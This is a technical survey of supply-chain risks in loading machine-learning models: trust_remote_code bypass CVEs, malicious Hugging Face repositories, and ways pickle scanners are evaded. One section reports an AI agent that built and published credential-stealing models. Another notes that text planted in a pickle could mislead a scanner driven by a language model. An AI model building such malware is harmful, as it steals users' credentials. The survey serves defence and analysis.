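If the caller sets no revision for the code, the library logs a warning to check for malicious additions whenever it downloads a new version of a Python file. It then executes the file in the same call, without waiting for the user to check it. Setting the revision to a branch name such as "main" suppresses the warning, even though the code on a branch can change.

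Even a complete pin doesn't cover everything the code downloads. Siddiq and colleagues ran the code checker Bandit on the Python files in Hugging Face repositories and got 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads from the hub. Bandit's rule flags downloads that don't specify a commit. Many of these probably fetch only weights or a tokenizer, but the files they fetch can change even if the code stays the same.

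### Names, owners and signatures

A repository's address consists of an account name and a model name, neither of which permanently identifies a person. In November 2026, one Hugging Face account published malicious models under two names within five hours.

The opposite situation, where one name passes to a new owner, is more dangerous for existing users. If some-lab gave up its account name and a stranger could register it, every unpinned call to some-lab/hello-model would fetch the stranger's files. Pinning a call to a commit hash protects against this because Git calculates the hash from the repository's content and history. The new owner can't put different code under the old hash, so a pinned call either gets the old code or fails.

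A digital signature helps if an intruder takes over the publisher's hub account but doesn't have the publisher's signing key. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm only which organisation owns an account, and Siddiq and colleagues stress that a badge is not a security audit.

Neither a pin nor a signature shows what the code does, so someone still has to read it. The pin then ensures that the version they read is the one that runs.

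### How many repositories contain custom code

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom loading code on five platforms:

| Platform | With custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.74% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.20% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.65% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

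OpenMMLab's figure is 100% because the study included all its repositories without checking for particular files. The totals for the larger hubs probably overlap. New repositories on OpenCSG peaked at 3,863 in August 2024, after the platform added a way to copy repositories from elsewhere in bulk.

The 1.74% share counts every repository equally, including the many that nobody uses, so it doesn't show how common custom code is among the models people use. It also isn't comparable to the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found for pickle files, because they covered only popular repositories. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link that peak to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen3 in the same month, but their only evidence is the timing. Düzgün's scan in late November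 2026 covered over 50% more Hugging Face models than the study did, so the number with custom code is probably higher now too.

The platforms also differ in how they handle consent. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before accepting it, which is feasible for 16 repositories but not for two million. PyTorch Hub has a `trust_repo` setting and can ask the user before running a repository's code. ModelScope shows a warning only after the download. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms ran custom code in a full sandbox during loading.

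### What code analysers found

Many Python files in a model repository, such as old scripts and utilities, are not involved in loading the model. Siddiq and colleagues therefore started from the files that the loading libraries import and traced which other code these could reach. They found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files, just over half, could run during loading.

They checked these files with four tools. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure programming patterns, while YARA searches for text and byte sequences that match a set of rules, in this case 7,657 rules from public collections. The results for Hugging Face were:

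| Tool | Repositories with findings | Most common finding | Share of the tool's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | Use of `assert` | 78.16% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Use of NumPy in PyTorch code | 42.29% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparison of a secret that could leak through timing | 98.48% |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a 3D graphics format | 82.54% |

Most of these findings concern the quality of the code. An `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false, for example if two arrays have different shapes. Bandit warns about `assert` statements because Python skips them in optimised mode. Bandit's most common high-severity finding, a Jinja setting that matters for web pages, occurred only 56 times.

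CodeQL reported 34,132 possible timing leaks, in which an attacker could guess a secret by measuring how long a comparison takes. Siddiq and colleagues see this as a sign of poor handling of secrets. But code that processes text constantly compares language model tokens, and CodeQL may be misidentifying these as login tokens. If so, most of the warnings are false alarms.

Apart from the NumPy warnings, Semgrep's findings are more relevant to security. Nearly two thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialisation, mainly through pickle, and it also found 494 uses of `eval`, which executes a string as Python code. An attacker could exploit such code by giving it a malicious file or string, even if its authors intended no harm.

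Of the four tools, only YARA was aimed at malware. It mostly matched file formats and text that programs use to detect virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of embedded malware in these matches.

The results don't show which hub is safest. Bandit flagged a larger share of repositories on OpenCSG than on ModelScope (31.92% versus 6.73%), while Semgrep flagged a larger share on ModelScope than on OpenCSG (15.94% versus 4.54%).

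An absence of warnings is equally weak evidence that a repository is harmless. A module can steal credentials with a few lines that read the process's settings and send them to a website. Legitimate programs also read settings and send data to websites, and the theft does not require a programming error. Hub scanners have a similar weakness with Python files.

### What developers discuss

To learn how developers deal with the flag, Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions and sorted them by topic. They were 297 pull requests (proposed code changes), 222 issue reports and 27 discussion threads from GitHub, 39 posts from the Hugging Face forum and 27 from Stack Overflow. Nearly half were pull requests, so the sample represents software maintainers better than it represents people who only load models.

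Some developers wrongly thought that the `trust_remote_code` flag only let the library read a model's metadata, or that choosing a revision also turned the flag on. Others weren't sure which files would run or whether anything isolated them from the rest of the computer.

Many complaints were about compatibility. Higher-level functions did not always pass the flag to the function that loads the model, and some hosting services refused to run custom code. Error messages often gave little help. Turning the flag on everywhere is an obvious thing for a user with these problems to try.

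Others wanted to avoid remote code altogether. Some benchmarks and leaderboards prohibit it, and some developers copied repositories and edited the files to load a model without the flag, but these copies don't receive the author's later corrections. Many asked instead for the model's code to become part of the official library, which would remove the need for the flag but give the library's maintainers more code to review.

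### A fake Llama model built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported that an AI agent had built and published models that steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives the details. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, an offensive security system, running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

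The agent's first model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, had three ways to run code. Its `config.json` had `auto_map` entries that pointed to malicious Python files. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template contained code meant to escape the Jinja sandbox. PyTorch's default weights-only mode blocks the pickle files, and the sandboxed engine in Transformers blocks the template. On an up-to-date system, only the Python files would still work, and they would run for anyone who set `trust_remote_code=True`.

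The program collected environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, and any access token for Kubernetes, which manages programs on groups of servers. It uploaded this data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using a write token included in the code. Limiting a company's servers to connections with Hugging Face would not have stopped this, because the stolen data went to the same site the model came from. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

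The agent first ran the program 14 seconds after the upload, in a test on its own machine. The test published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, from which JFrog learned that the agent had made the model.

The agent then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would react. Five hours after the first model appeared, the same account, now renamed, offered mistral-7b-utterance. This repository contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The attack did not need weights, because Transformers imports the Python files before loading any. The code looked for folders and database settings that seem to belong to one particular model-serving platform.

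Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims. The case is therefore evidence that an agent can build such an attack, but not that the attack worked on anyone else.

### The Qwen2 look-alikes

A campaign that began in September 2026 used the same flag and reached real servers. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, describes how the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2. They targeted people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on GPU servers.

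If the user had allowed remote code, the malicious program started before any model loaded. The attacker didn't need a software vulnerability. The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained a script but no model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed competing miners. Some versions gave the attacker remote access to the server, and a later one could break out of a container, a common way of isolating programs.

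By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. As with the malicious GGUF models, the download count doesn't show how many machines were infected. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet, which Pluto Security estimates received about $5,000, is better evidence that the attack worked. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, begin mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

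Transformers has built-in classes for Llama, Mistral and Qwen2, so ordinary versions of these models load without the flag. If a repository with one of these names requires custom code, the user has good reason to stop. This check would have caught both of the agent's models and the Qwen2 imitations, but it doesn't help with a new architecture.

Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts from the campaign's first wave after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from another account was still available. Antipov advises anyone who loaded a suspicious model with `trust_remote_code` on to look for signs of an intrusion and replace every credential that the server could access, because deleting the miner may leave the attacker's remote access in place.

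## Code that ran although trust_remote_code was off

Users expect that loading a model with `trust_remote_code` off will not run any Python code from a repository. In 2026, security researchers found ways to run repository code anyway in Transformers, Diffusers and vLLM. LMDeploy, another program for serving models, turned the flag on for all its users.

The security principle behind such a safeguard is complete mediation, which requires a check to cover every path to the action it guards. Here, that action is importing Python from a repository. If ten functions in a library can do this, the library needs the check in all ten, or in a single function that all ten have to call.

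A check on the right code path can still fail because of timing. Suppose a library reads config.json, finds no custom code and then downloads the rest of the repository. If the owner adds a file containing `print("hello")` and changes config.json to refer to it after the check but before the download, the library checks one version of the repository and runs another. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

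### A configuration value that led to an import

CVE-2026-4372, the Transformers bug that let config.json name a repository of code, is a failure of complete mediation. The company that found it also found the Qwen2 look-alikes. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the bug through three steps:

1. Transformers copied every field in config.json to its configuration object, including internal fields that only the library's own code was supposed to set.
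2. One internal field selected the routine for computing attention. If its value had the form `owner/name`, the library treated it as the address of a kernel repository.
3. The library downloaded that repository and imported it as a Python package, which executed the package's top-level statements.

The kernel import did not check `trust_remote_code`. The developers had anticipated part of the problem. The library ignored the public name of the attention setting when reading a configuration file, and it removed the internal name when saving one. But it didn't remove the internal name when reading a file, so an attacker could use that name to supply a value.

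According to Pluto Security, the bug affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user has installed the optional kernels package. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives a wider range, all versions before 5.3.0. The narrower range is more credible because Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code path to a change made in August 2025. Users who follow the version range on the Kimi K2.7 card are therefore exposed only if they have installed the kernels package.

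Affected versions of Transformers had about 232 million downloads before the fix, but the kernels package had only about 1.7 million in the same period, so most of those copies were probably not vulnerable. Pluto Security argues that kernels concentrated the risk, because it is common on GPU servers that hold cloud credentials and training data.

Since version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, Transformers has ignored two internal fields in config.json and required `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's kernels-community organisation. The ignored fields form a denylist, and Pluto Security warns that developers may overlook another dangerous field. The consent requirement would still apply in that case, because it applies to the import itself, whichever field supplied the address.

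Many users had no reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of kernel fixes, without explaining it or giving its severity, and the public vulnerability record did not appear until 81 days later. By then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but reports no real cases. GCVE's record includes a statistical model's estimate from September 2026 that the probability of exploitation is about 0.5%. However, an attack would have left little evidence, because the model loads normally and the library shows no warning. Users can search their downloaded config.json files for the field `_attn_implementation_internal`, which should not appear in a published model.

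### Diffusers checked at download and imported later

The security company Zafran gave the name FaceHugger to a group of vulnerabilities in Diffusers before version 0.38.0. Some Diffusers models come with a custom pipeline, which is Python code that combines the parts of an image generator. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that `from_pretrained` first called a download function, which checked whether the load involved custom code. `from_pretrained` then read the configuration again from disk, determined which Python file to use and imported it without repeating the check.

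Repository code could run whenever these two stages saw different things:

| Vulnerability | Situation | What the check examined | What the library then ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The caller names no custom pipeline | Whether anything asked for custom code | A file that matched the text form of the missing name |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The owner changes the repository during the load | The configuration before the change | Code from after the change |
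| CVE-2026-44513 | The model and the pipeline come from different repositories | The model repository's file list | Code from the pipeline's repository |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The model is in a local folder, the pipeline on the hub | Nothing | Code from the hub |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The model is in a local folder with custom components | Nothing | Code from the folder |

Zaban and Shani attribute all of these vulnerabilities to a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, but only CVE-2026-45804 needs the repository to change at a particular moment. The others work on a repository that never changes, so they are better described as failures of complete mediation.

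The timing attack is also the hardest to carry out. In Zaban and Shani's local tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to make the change, and the attack failed if the victim already had all the files in the cache. An attacker could hardly target a specific person this way. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly publish malicious versions for brief periods and compromise a small share of the people downloading it. Pinning the model to a commit hash prevents this attack because both requests then fetch the same version.

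Transformers has a related flaw that affects people who have turned trust_remote_code on. Zaban and Shani found that some functions look up the latest commit when they read the configuration, then look it up again when they fetch the Python files. The library can therefore import code that is newer than the configuration. It logs its usual warning about new code files but executes them anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and pinning a revision avoids it.

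Hugging Face released the fix in Diffusers 0.38.0 on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zafran's report. According to OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), the fix moved the check into the function that fetches every custom module, whether from the hub or a local folder. The three situations under CVE-2026-44513 now end with an error. Zaban and Shani report no attacks, and HOL's *Diffusers* (2026), an entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, did not mark CVE-2026-44513 as exploited when the site last checked its sources on 26 November.

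### Saving code before asking for consent

CVE-2026-80047, the Transformers bug that saved a Python file too early, is a weaker failure. With the flag off, nothing from the repository ran.

The bug affects repositories that supply their own procedure for generating text. Transformers copied the Python file containing it to the module cache before prompting the user for consent, and the file stayed on disk if the user refused. The classes that load models, configurations and tokenizers prompt the user before they fetch any code.

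An attack succeeds only if something later imports the saved file. CERT/CC warns that a program that reuses the cache might import it during a later load that the user does trust. This would take a second mistake, whereas exploiting CVE-2026-4372 took a single ordinary call. Both vulnerabilities have a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, so an administrator can't use the score to decide which to fix first.

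The bug affects versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, and version 5.17.0 fixes it. CERT/CC's original note of 1 September 2026 gave the range as 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 and listed no patch. Someone who read only that note could wrongly conclude that a version such as 5.10 was safe. CERT/CC reports no attacks.

The same function had a more serious flaw that Hugging Face fixed in June 2026. According to SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, the function ran a text-generation procedure from a local folder without requiring `trust_remote_code`, because it treated local files as trusted. Diffusers relied on the same assumption, which is wrong because copying a stranger's repository to a local folder does not make its code safer.

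### Tools that set the flag for the user

LMDeploy is a toolkit for compressing and serving language models. Every time it loaded a model, the function that detected the model's architecture passed `trust_remote_code=True` to Transformers. Users had no option to turn the flag off. ibondarenko1 (2026), in *LMDeploy*, compares this with vLLM, Transformers and Hugging Face's serving program, TGI, all of which leave the flag off unless the user sets it. LMDeploy's developers probably turned it on because their own models need custom code.

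OSV's *LMDeploy* (2026) lists versions up to 0.12.3 as affected and 0.13.0 as patched. ibondarenko1 reports no attacks. The original advisory included no demonstration, because Transformers is documented to run repository code when the flag is on, but a later note refers to evidence from a test run. ibondarenko1 later withdrew the advisory's original description of the flaw as a way to attack the supply chain, since the user chooses the repository, and reduced the severity to 5.5 out of 10. The lower score seems fair for a user who knows what LMDeploy does, but a user who relies on the default in Transformers would not know that it no longer applied.

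The check in Transformers worked correctly here. It tested whether the caller had allowed remote code, and LMDeploy had already set `trust_remote_code` to `True`. In CVE-2026-4372, by contrast, Transformers imported the kernel without checking the setting. A developer can fix a bypassed check by adding it to the code path that lacks it or by moving it closer to the import. Neither fix helps if the check receives the wrong value, so the developer has to make sure that the value comes from the user.

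LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images, contains a second model that Transformers loads separately. According to NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-5241*, Transformers read the value of `trust_remote_code` for this second load from the downloaded config.json. The repository's author could therefore enable remote code even if the user had explicitly set the flag to False. GitLab's advisory database lists all Transformers versions before 5.5.0 as affected, including the release that fixed CVE-2026-4372.

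The two kinds of failure also require different searches. Many organisations search their own programs for `trust_remote_code=True`, which finds neither kind. Searching a serving tool's source code would have found the setting in LMDeploy, but not the LightGlue bug, where the value came from a file, or the kernel import, which didn't use the flag.

### Three rounds of fixes in vLLM

vLLM leaves the flag off by default, but three successive vulnerabilities let repository code run anyway:

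| Vulnerability | Affected versions | What ran repository code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Before 0.11.1 | The configuration class for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models |
| CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | The part of vLLM that selects a class for any model |
| CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | The files for two architectures, which set the flag to True |

NVD's *CVE-2025-66448* explains that the configuration class imported whatever `auto_map` named. After vLLM's developers fixed this, OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026) reported the same mistake in code that ran for every model when the server started. The second flaw was broader because it didn't depend on the type of model.

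Researchers found the third problem after both fixes were in place. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files* (2026) names the affected architectures as nemotron_vl and kimi_k25. The name kimi_k25 also appears in the Python files of the Kimi K2.7 Code repository. Unlike LMDeploy, which gave users no choice, vLLM let them turn trust_remote_code off. But when it loaded the image processor for a kimi_k25 model, it passed trust_remote_code=True to Transformers even if the user had started the server with the flag off.

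INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the third problem under a different number and describes it as an incomplete fix of the other two. More precisely, each patch fixed only the path that had been reported and left the others unfixed. The two OSV advisories describe what an attacker could do but mention no attacks.

### Putting the check at the import

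The first two bypasses in vLLM occurred because its code did not check trust_remote_code before calling a Transformers function that fetches and executes a repository's Python file. The function did not check for the user's consent itself, so every program that called it had to. If the function had required consent before importing anything, a missing check in the calling program would have caused an error instead of running the code.

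Diffusers 0.38.0 follows this design. A developer who adds a new way to load a model doesn't have to think about the flag if the new path uses the common function. The check also applies to the file the library is about to run, so it no longer matters what an earlier request returned.

This works only if all imports of downloaded code go through that function. The kernel loader in Transformers imported code through a separate package, so it needed its own check. PyTorch's weights-only mode had a similar problem with TorchScript files.

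If a library checks trust_remote_code only at the import, users may download a large model before learning that it needs custom code. The library can avoid this by also checking the configuration at the start. This early check saves time, but security depends only on the check at the import.

### Removing the feature

Dataset repositories on Hugging Face could once include a loading script, a Python file that the `datasets` library executed to read the data. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Hugging Face first put these scripts behind `trust_remote_code`, then removed support for them in version 4.0.0 of the library, in July 2025. The blog cites earlier research that monitored more than 176,000 datasets on the hub and found nine malicious loading scripts.

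Without script loading, the library has no script import to guard, so there is no flag for another tool to set and no code path that a developer can forget to protect. The change creates work for people whose data only a script can read. Someone has to convert the data to a plain format such as Parquet, which stores tables, or users have to stay on an old version of the library and forgo later fixes. Most datasets need conversion only once, since the result is just data.

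Removing support for custom code from Transformers would be more disruptive than keeping it, because people could not use a new architecture until the library had built-in classes for it. Keeping it means that developers have to guard every import and users have to install the fixes. As a compromise, the kernel fix in Transformers lets users load kernels from Hugging Face's own organisation without giving consent, but they have to trust its maintainers.

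Removing a feature from a library also doesn't remove it from other software. In the July 2026 breach, a year after version 4.0.0, one of the two ways into Hugging Face's systems was still a loader that ran remote code from a dataset. As trackr.live points out, a change to the library on users' computers doesn't show what the company's servers still run.

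## What scanners of model hubs can and cannot detect

A scanner's label doesn't restrict what a model file can do when someone loads it. If the label is wrong, the code runs.

Static scanners read a file without loading it. For a pickle, they list the functions and classes it imports and compare the names with a denylist, an allowlist or both. Dynamic scanners load the file in an isolated environment and record the resulting system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start a program or connect to a server.

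Static and dynamic scanners can give different results for the same file even if both work correctly, because a static scanner examines what the file could call, while a dynamic scanner examines what it did when run. For the 29-byte pickle that prints "hello", a static scanner finds the name `builtins.print` at the start of the file and looks it up in its lists. A dynamic scanner detects only a process writing a word to the screen and reports nothing, because harmless programs do the same.

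### What Hugging Face scans and what its labels mean

Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A completed scan gives the file an "ok" or "infected" badge. If a file has neither, the scan may be queued or running, or it may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean the file is clean. One unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository.

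Hugging Face also runs PickleScan, a static scanner, on pickle files, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site displays each file's imports. Outside companies also supply scan results. JFrog's scanner is designed to reduce false alarms, because code in model weights is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers Keras files as well as pickles, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on that company.

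PickleScan uses both a denylist and an allowlist, and its three labels appear to be based on these lists. The table shows how often each label occurred among 8,859 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in recent, popular repositories.

| Label | Imports in the file | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All on the list of safe imports | 5,840 |
| Caution | At least one on neither list | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | At least one on the list of dangerous imports | 21 |

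Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO image models whose files use `getattr` to rebuild the model. A third of the files carry the "caution" label, so it is easy to ignore. Checking such a file properly takes work. Kellas and colleagues concluded that a popular Flair model with suspicious imports was harmless only after reading both the file's operations and the library's source code.

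Hugging Face doesn't guarantee that files it labels "safe" are safe. It describes its scan as "not 100% foolproof" and says it maintains its import lists on a best-effort basis. A reply in the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive* quotes this disclaimer to a publisher who asked how to report a label that seemed wrong.

Hugging Face does more scanning than its competitors. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub as of October 2025.

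### Error rates on 336 models

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on the 84 malicious and 252 benign models they had collected to evaluate their own loader, PickleBall. ModelScan, from Protect AI, is a static scanner that uses a denylist. ModelTracer, by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, is a dynamic scanner that flags a model if it starts a program, creates a network socket, opens a connection or changes a file's permissions.

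ModelScan missed nine malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 benign ones. ModelTracer missed 40 and wrongly flagged none. Kellas and colleagues give these causes for ModelScan's misses:

- Five models called functions that were not on the denylist.
- Three used functions such as NumPy's array loader to bring in further code while running, so the harmful part was not visible in the file's imports.
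- One contained several STOP instructions, and ModelScan quit reading at the first. Python's loader also stops there, so the rest could run only if another program loaded it separately.

ModelTracer missed models that read or wrote files, because none of its four alarms covers file access.

The paper's results table lists 16 false alarms for ModelScan, but its text says there were none. The table is probably right, because *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) also reports nine misses and 16 false alarms from running ModelScan on the same files. It attributes the false alarms to benign models that use `getattr`.

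Ali and Case tested several other scanners on this collection, including their own, ModelShield. The table combines their results with the ModelTracer figures from Kellas and colleagues.

| Scanner | Type | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Static | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Static | 82 | 252 |
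| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 40 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 37 | 0 |

DynaHug caught every malicious model only because it flagged all 336 files. It learns normal system calls from models that generate text, so it classifies other kinds of models as abnormal.

ModelShield avoids false alarms by looking for harmful sequences of actions rather than single actions. One call to `torch.load` can cause thousands of system calls, most of them from PyTorch and other libraries. ModelShield traces each system call back to the model operation that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 patterns. For example, it reports theft if a model reads a private key, connects to an outside address and sends about as many bytes as it read, but not if the model only reads the key.

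Ali and Case examined the 37 files labelled malicious that ModelShield missed and found that 21 are harmless. Of these, 16 only print text, four write harmless files, and one is an ordinary text classifier with the wrong label. Qin and colleagues independently confirmed that the classifier is benign. Many of ModelTracer's 40 misses are probably similar files. But nine of ModelShield's misses would matter to some users because their code could have run on other machines. Five of these files needed packages that the test environment lacked, and four were written for Windows.

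The results also depend on how the tester runs a scanner. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, caught only two malicious models here because it failed to read PyTorch's archives. Qin and colleagues tested it on 92 malicious and 959 benign files. It missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it managed to scan, but it flagged 99.5% of the benign ones. PickleScan's false alarm rate was 6.3% in Ali and Case's test but 28.7% in that of Qin and colleagues, who appear to have counted unknown imports as alarms.

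### Why a denylist is never complete

A denylist has to name every function an attacker could use, but Python installations with machine-learning libraries contain a very large number of functions. Many were written for testing, debugging or installation and run a command or a string of code as one step. Security researchers call such functions gadgets.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) presents PickleCloak, a method for finding gadgets automatically. It found 133 gadgets, up to 89% of which got past the best scanner tested. Scanner developers can add these names to their denylists, and some have since extended them. But other libraries, or new versions of the same ones, may contain more gadgets.

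Attackers and researchers have got malicious files past Hugging Face's scanners. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two malicious models that the site had not flagged as unsafe. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the company's researcher Zanki calls PickleScan's denylist "not scalable or adaptable". Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a test file on Hugging Face that no scanner detected. It used a dangerous import to replace the expected model with one from the internet.

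Adding more names to a denylist also causes more false alarms. For example, `getattr` belongs on the list, but YOLO models use it to look up one of their own methods, and a list of names can't distinguish that use from a malicious one.

Qin and colleagues therefore developed DITTO, a scanner that examines how a file uses a function. It steps through the pickle's instructions without making any risky call and records what each call would have received. A language model then assesses whether the relevant steps are part of rebuilding the saved model. In the test with 1,051 files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones.

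This accuracy depends on the language model. DITTO missed 24 malicious files when it used GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default DeepSeek model, mostly obvious demonstrations that do no damage, and made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In seven of the 20 false alarms over three runs, the default model's reasoning described a harmless file but its verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker could also put text in the pickle to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and the scanner still detected the attack, which is only weak evidence that it resists such text.

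### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

A static scanner needs its own code to find the pickle inside a model file. Machine-learning libraries accept many kinds of archive and compression, including old ones kept for compatibility. If the library can open a file that the scanner can't, the user's computer runs instructions that the scanner never examined.

The PickleCloak study found 22 ways in which libraries load pickles, 19 of which no tested scanner covered. It also found nine kinds of file that cause an error in a scanner, seven of which got past every scanner. A malformed file, like the "hello" pickle without its last byte, can still run code before loading fails, so a scanner that gives up on an invalid file may miss a working attack.

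On 27 March 2026, an attacker used this weakness on Hugging Face by uploading a repository that posed as a Qwen2 language model, with its pickle in an old PyTorch archive layout. Loading the file gave the attacker a remote command line on the user's computer. Ali and Case report that the repository had 108 downloads in three days and that none of the site's scanners flagged it. A careful user could have noticed that the file was only 10.2 kB, when the weights should have taken up about 300 MB.

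Even a scanner that finds the right pickle can misinterpret its instructions. A rarely used pickle feature refers to functions by number, using a table in Python's memory. Qin and colleagues found that a file can change this table while loading, so that a number refers to a different function. ModelScan read both of their test files without an error and reported nothing. PickleScan flagged them because they import the module that holds the table, and that module was on neither of PickleScan's lists.

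DITTO doesn't have to find the pickle itself, because it lets the machine-learning library open the file and takes over only when the library is about to execute the pickle. This works if the user specifies which library will load the file, or if DITTO infers the library correctly from the file name.

### What program analysis cannot decide

Better lists and parsers would still not produce a perfect scanner. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program will print "hello". A program could run any computation that prints nothing and then call `print("hello")`. It would print "hello" only if the computation finished, so the analyser could tell whether any such computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. The same argument applies to a program that steals a password as its last step.

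A scanner can always list a pickle's instructions in full, because the pickle machine has no loops. The functions that the pickle calls are harder to predict, especially those that execute a string as Python code. When a scanner can't determine what such a call does, it must either flag the call and sometimes flag a harmless file, or allow it and sometimes miss an attack. A scanner that uses an allowlist doesn't need to predict what a call does, because it refuses every function that nobody has approved.

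Dynamic scanning shows only what a file did in one environment on one occasion. Malicious code can stay inactive until a certain date, a certain input, or the first time someone uses the model. It can also check whether it is running in a virtual machine, which scanners often use. In a scan of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, Ali and Case found 41 malicious ones, 19 of which acted only after loading. ModelTracer and DynaHug monitor only the loading phase, so they would miss such behaviour. ModelShield also runs each model on made-up input, but an attacker can choose a trigger that this input doesn't contain.

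### ShadowPickle and the names that scanners trust

Allowlists have a different weakness. They approve a function by its name and assume that the name still refers to the original function. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, tested this assumption along with two attacks on denylists. Each of their three attacks gets its harmful function from outside the pickle:

- **Installed package:** the pickle calls a command-running function from a little-known package on PyPI.
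- **File beside the model:** the pickle calls a function in a Python file that comes with the model.
- **Replaced module:** a package replaces a module from Python's standard library, and the pickle calls a trusted name in that module.

They put each attack into 1,000 ordinary models and tested five open-source tools, counting a refusal by weights-only loading as a detection.

| Tool | Installed package (of 1,000) | File beside the model (of 1,000) | Replaced module (of 1,000) | Benign models flagged (of 3,000) |
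|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The replaced-module attack evaded detection in 3,140 of 5,000 tests across the five tools, or 63%. It always got past PickleScan and ModelScan but never past Fickling, which also flagged nearly every benign model.

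The study covers ten scanners and four hubs. Five of the scanners are on Hugging Face, and the researchers tested them with only a few uploaded examples. Hugging Face's PickleScan marked the first two attacks as suspicious, but none of the five scanners detected the replaced module. The other three hubs add little evidence because GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner did not examine the upload.

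The replaced-module attack also got past weights-only loading, but only on a machine where the victim had already installed the attacker's package. That package changes `OrderedDict`, a dictionary type on PyTorch's list, so that it executes any text it receives. PyTorch still permits the name. The 39 refusals in the table had an incidental cause, and PyTorch refused none of the files after a small change to them. The result doesn't show that a checkpoint can get past the list on a machine without such a package. An attacker who can persuade a user to install a package may not need a model, because the package can run code itself.

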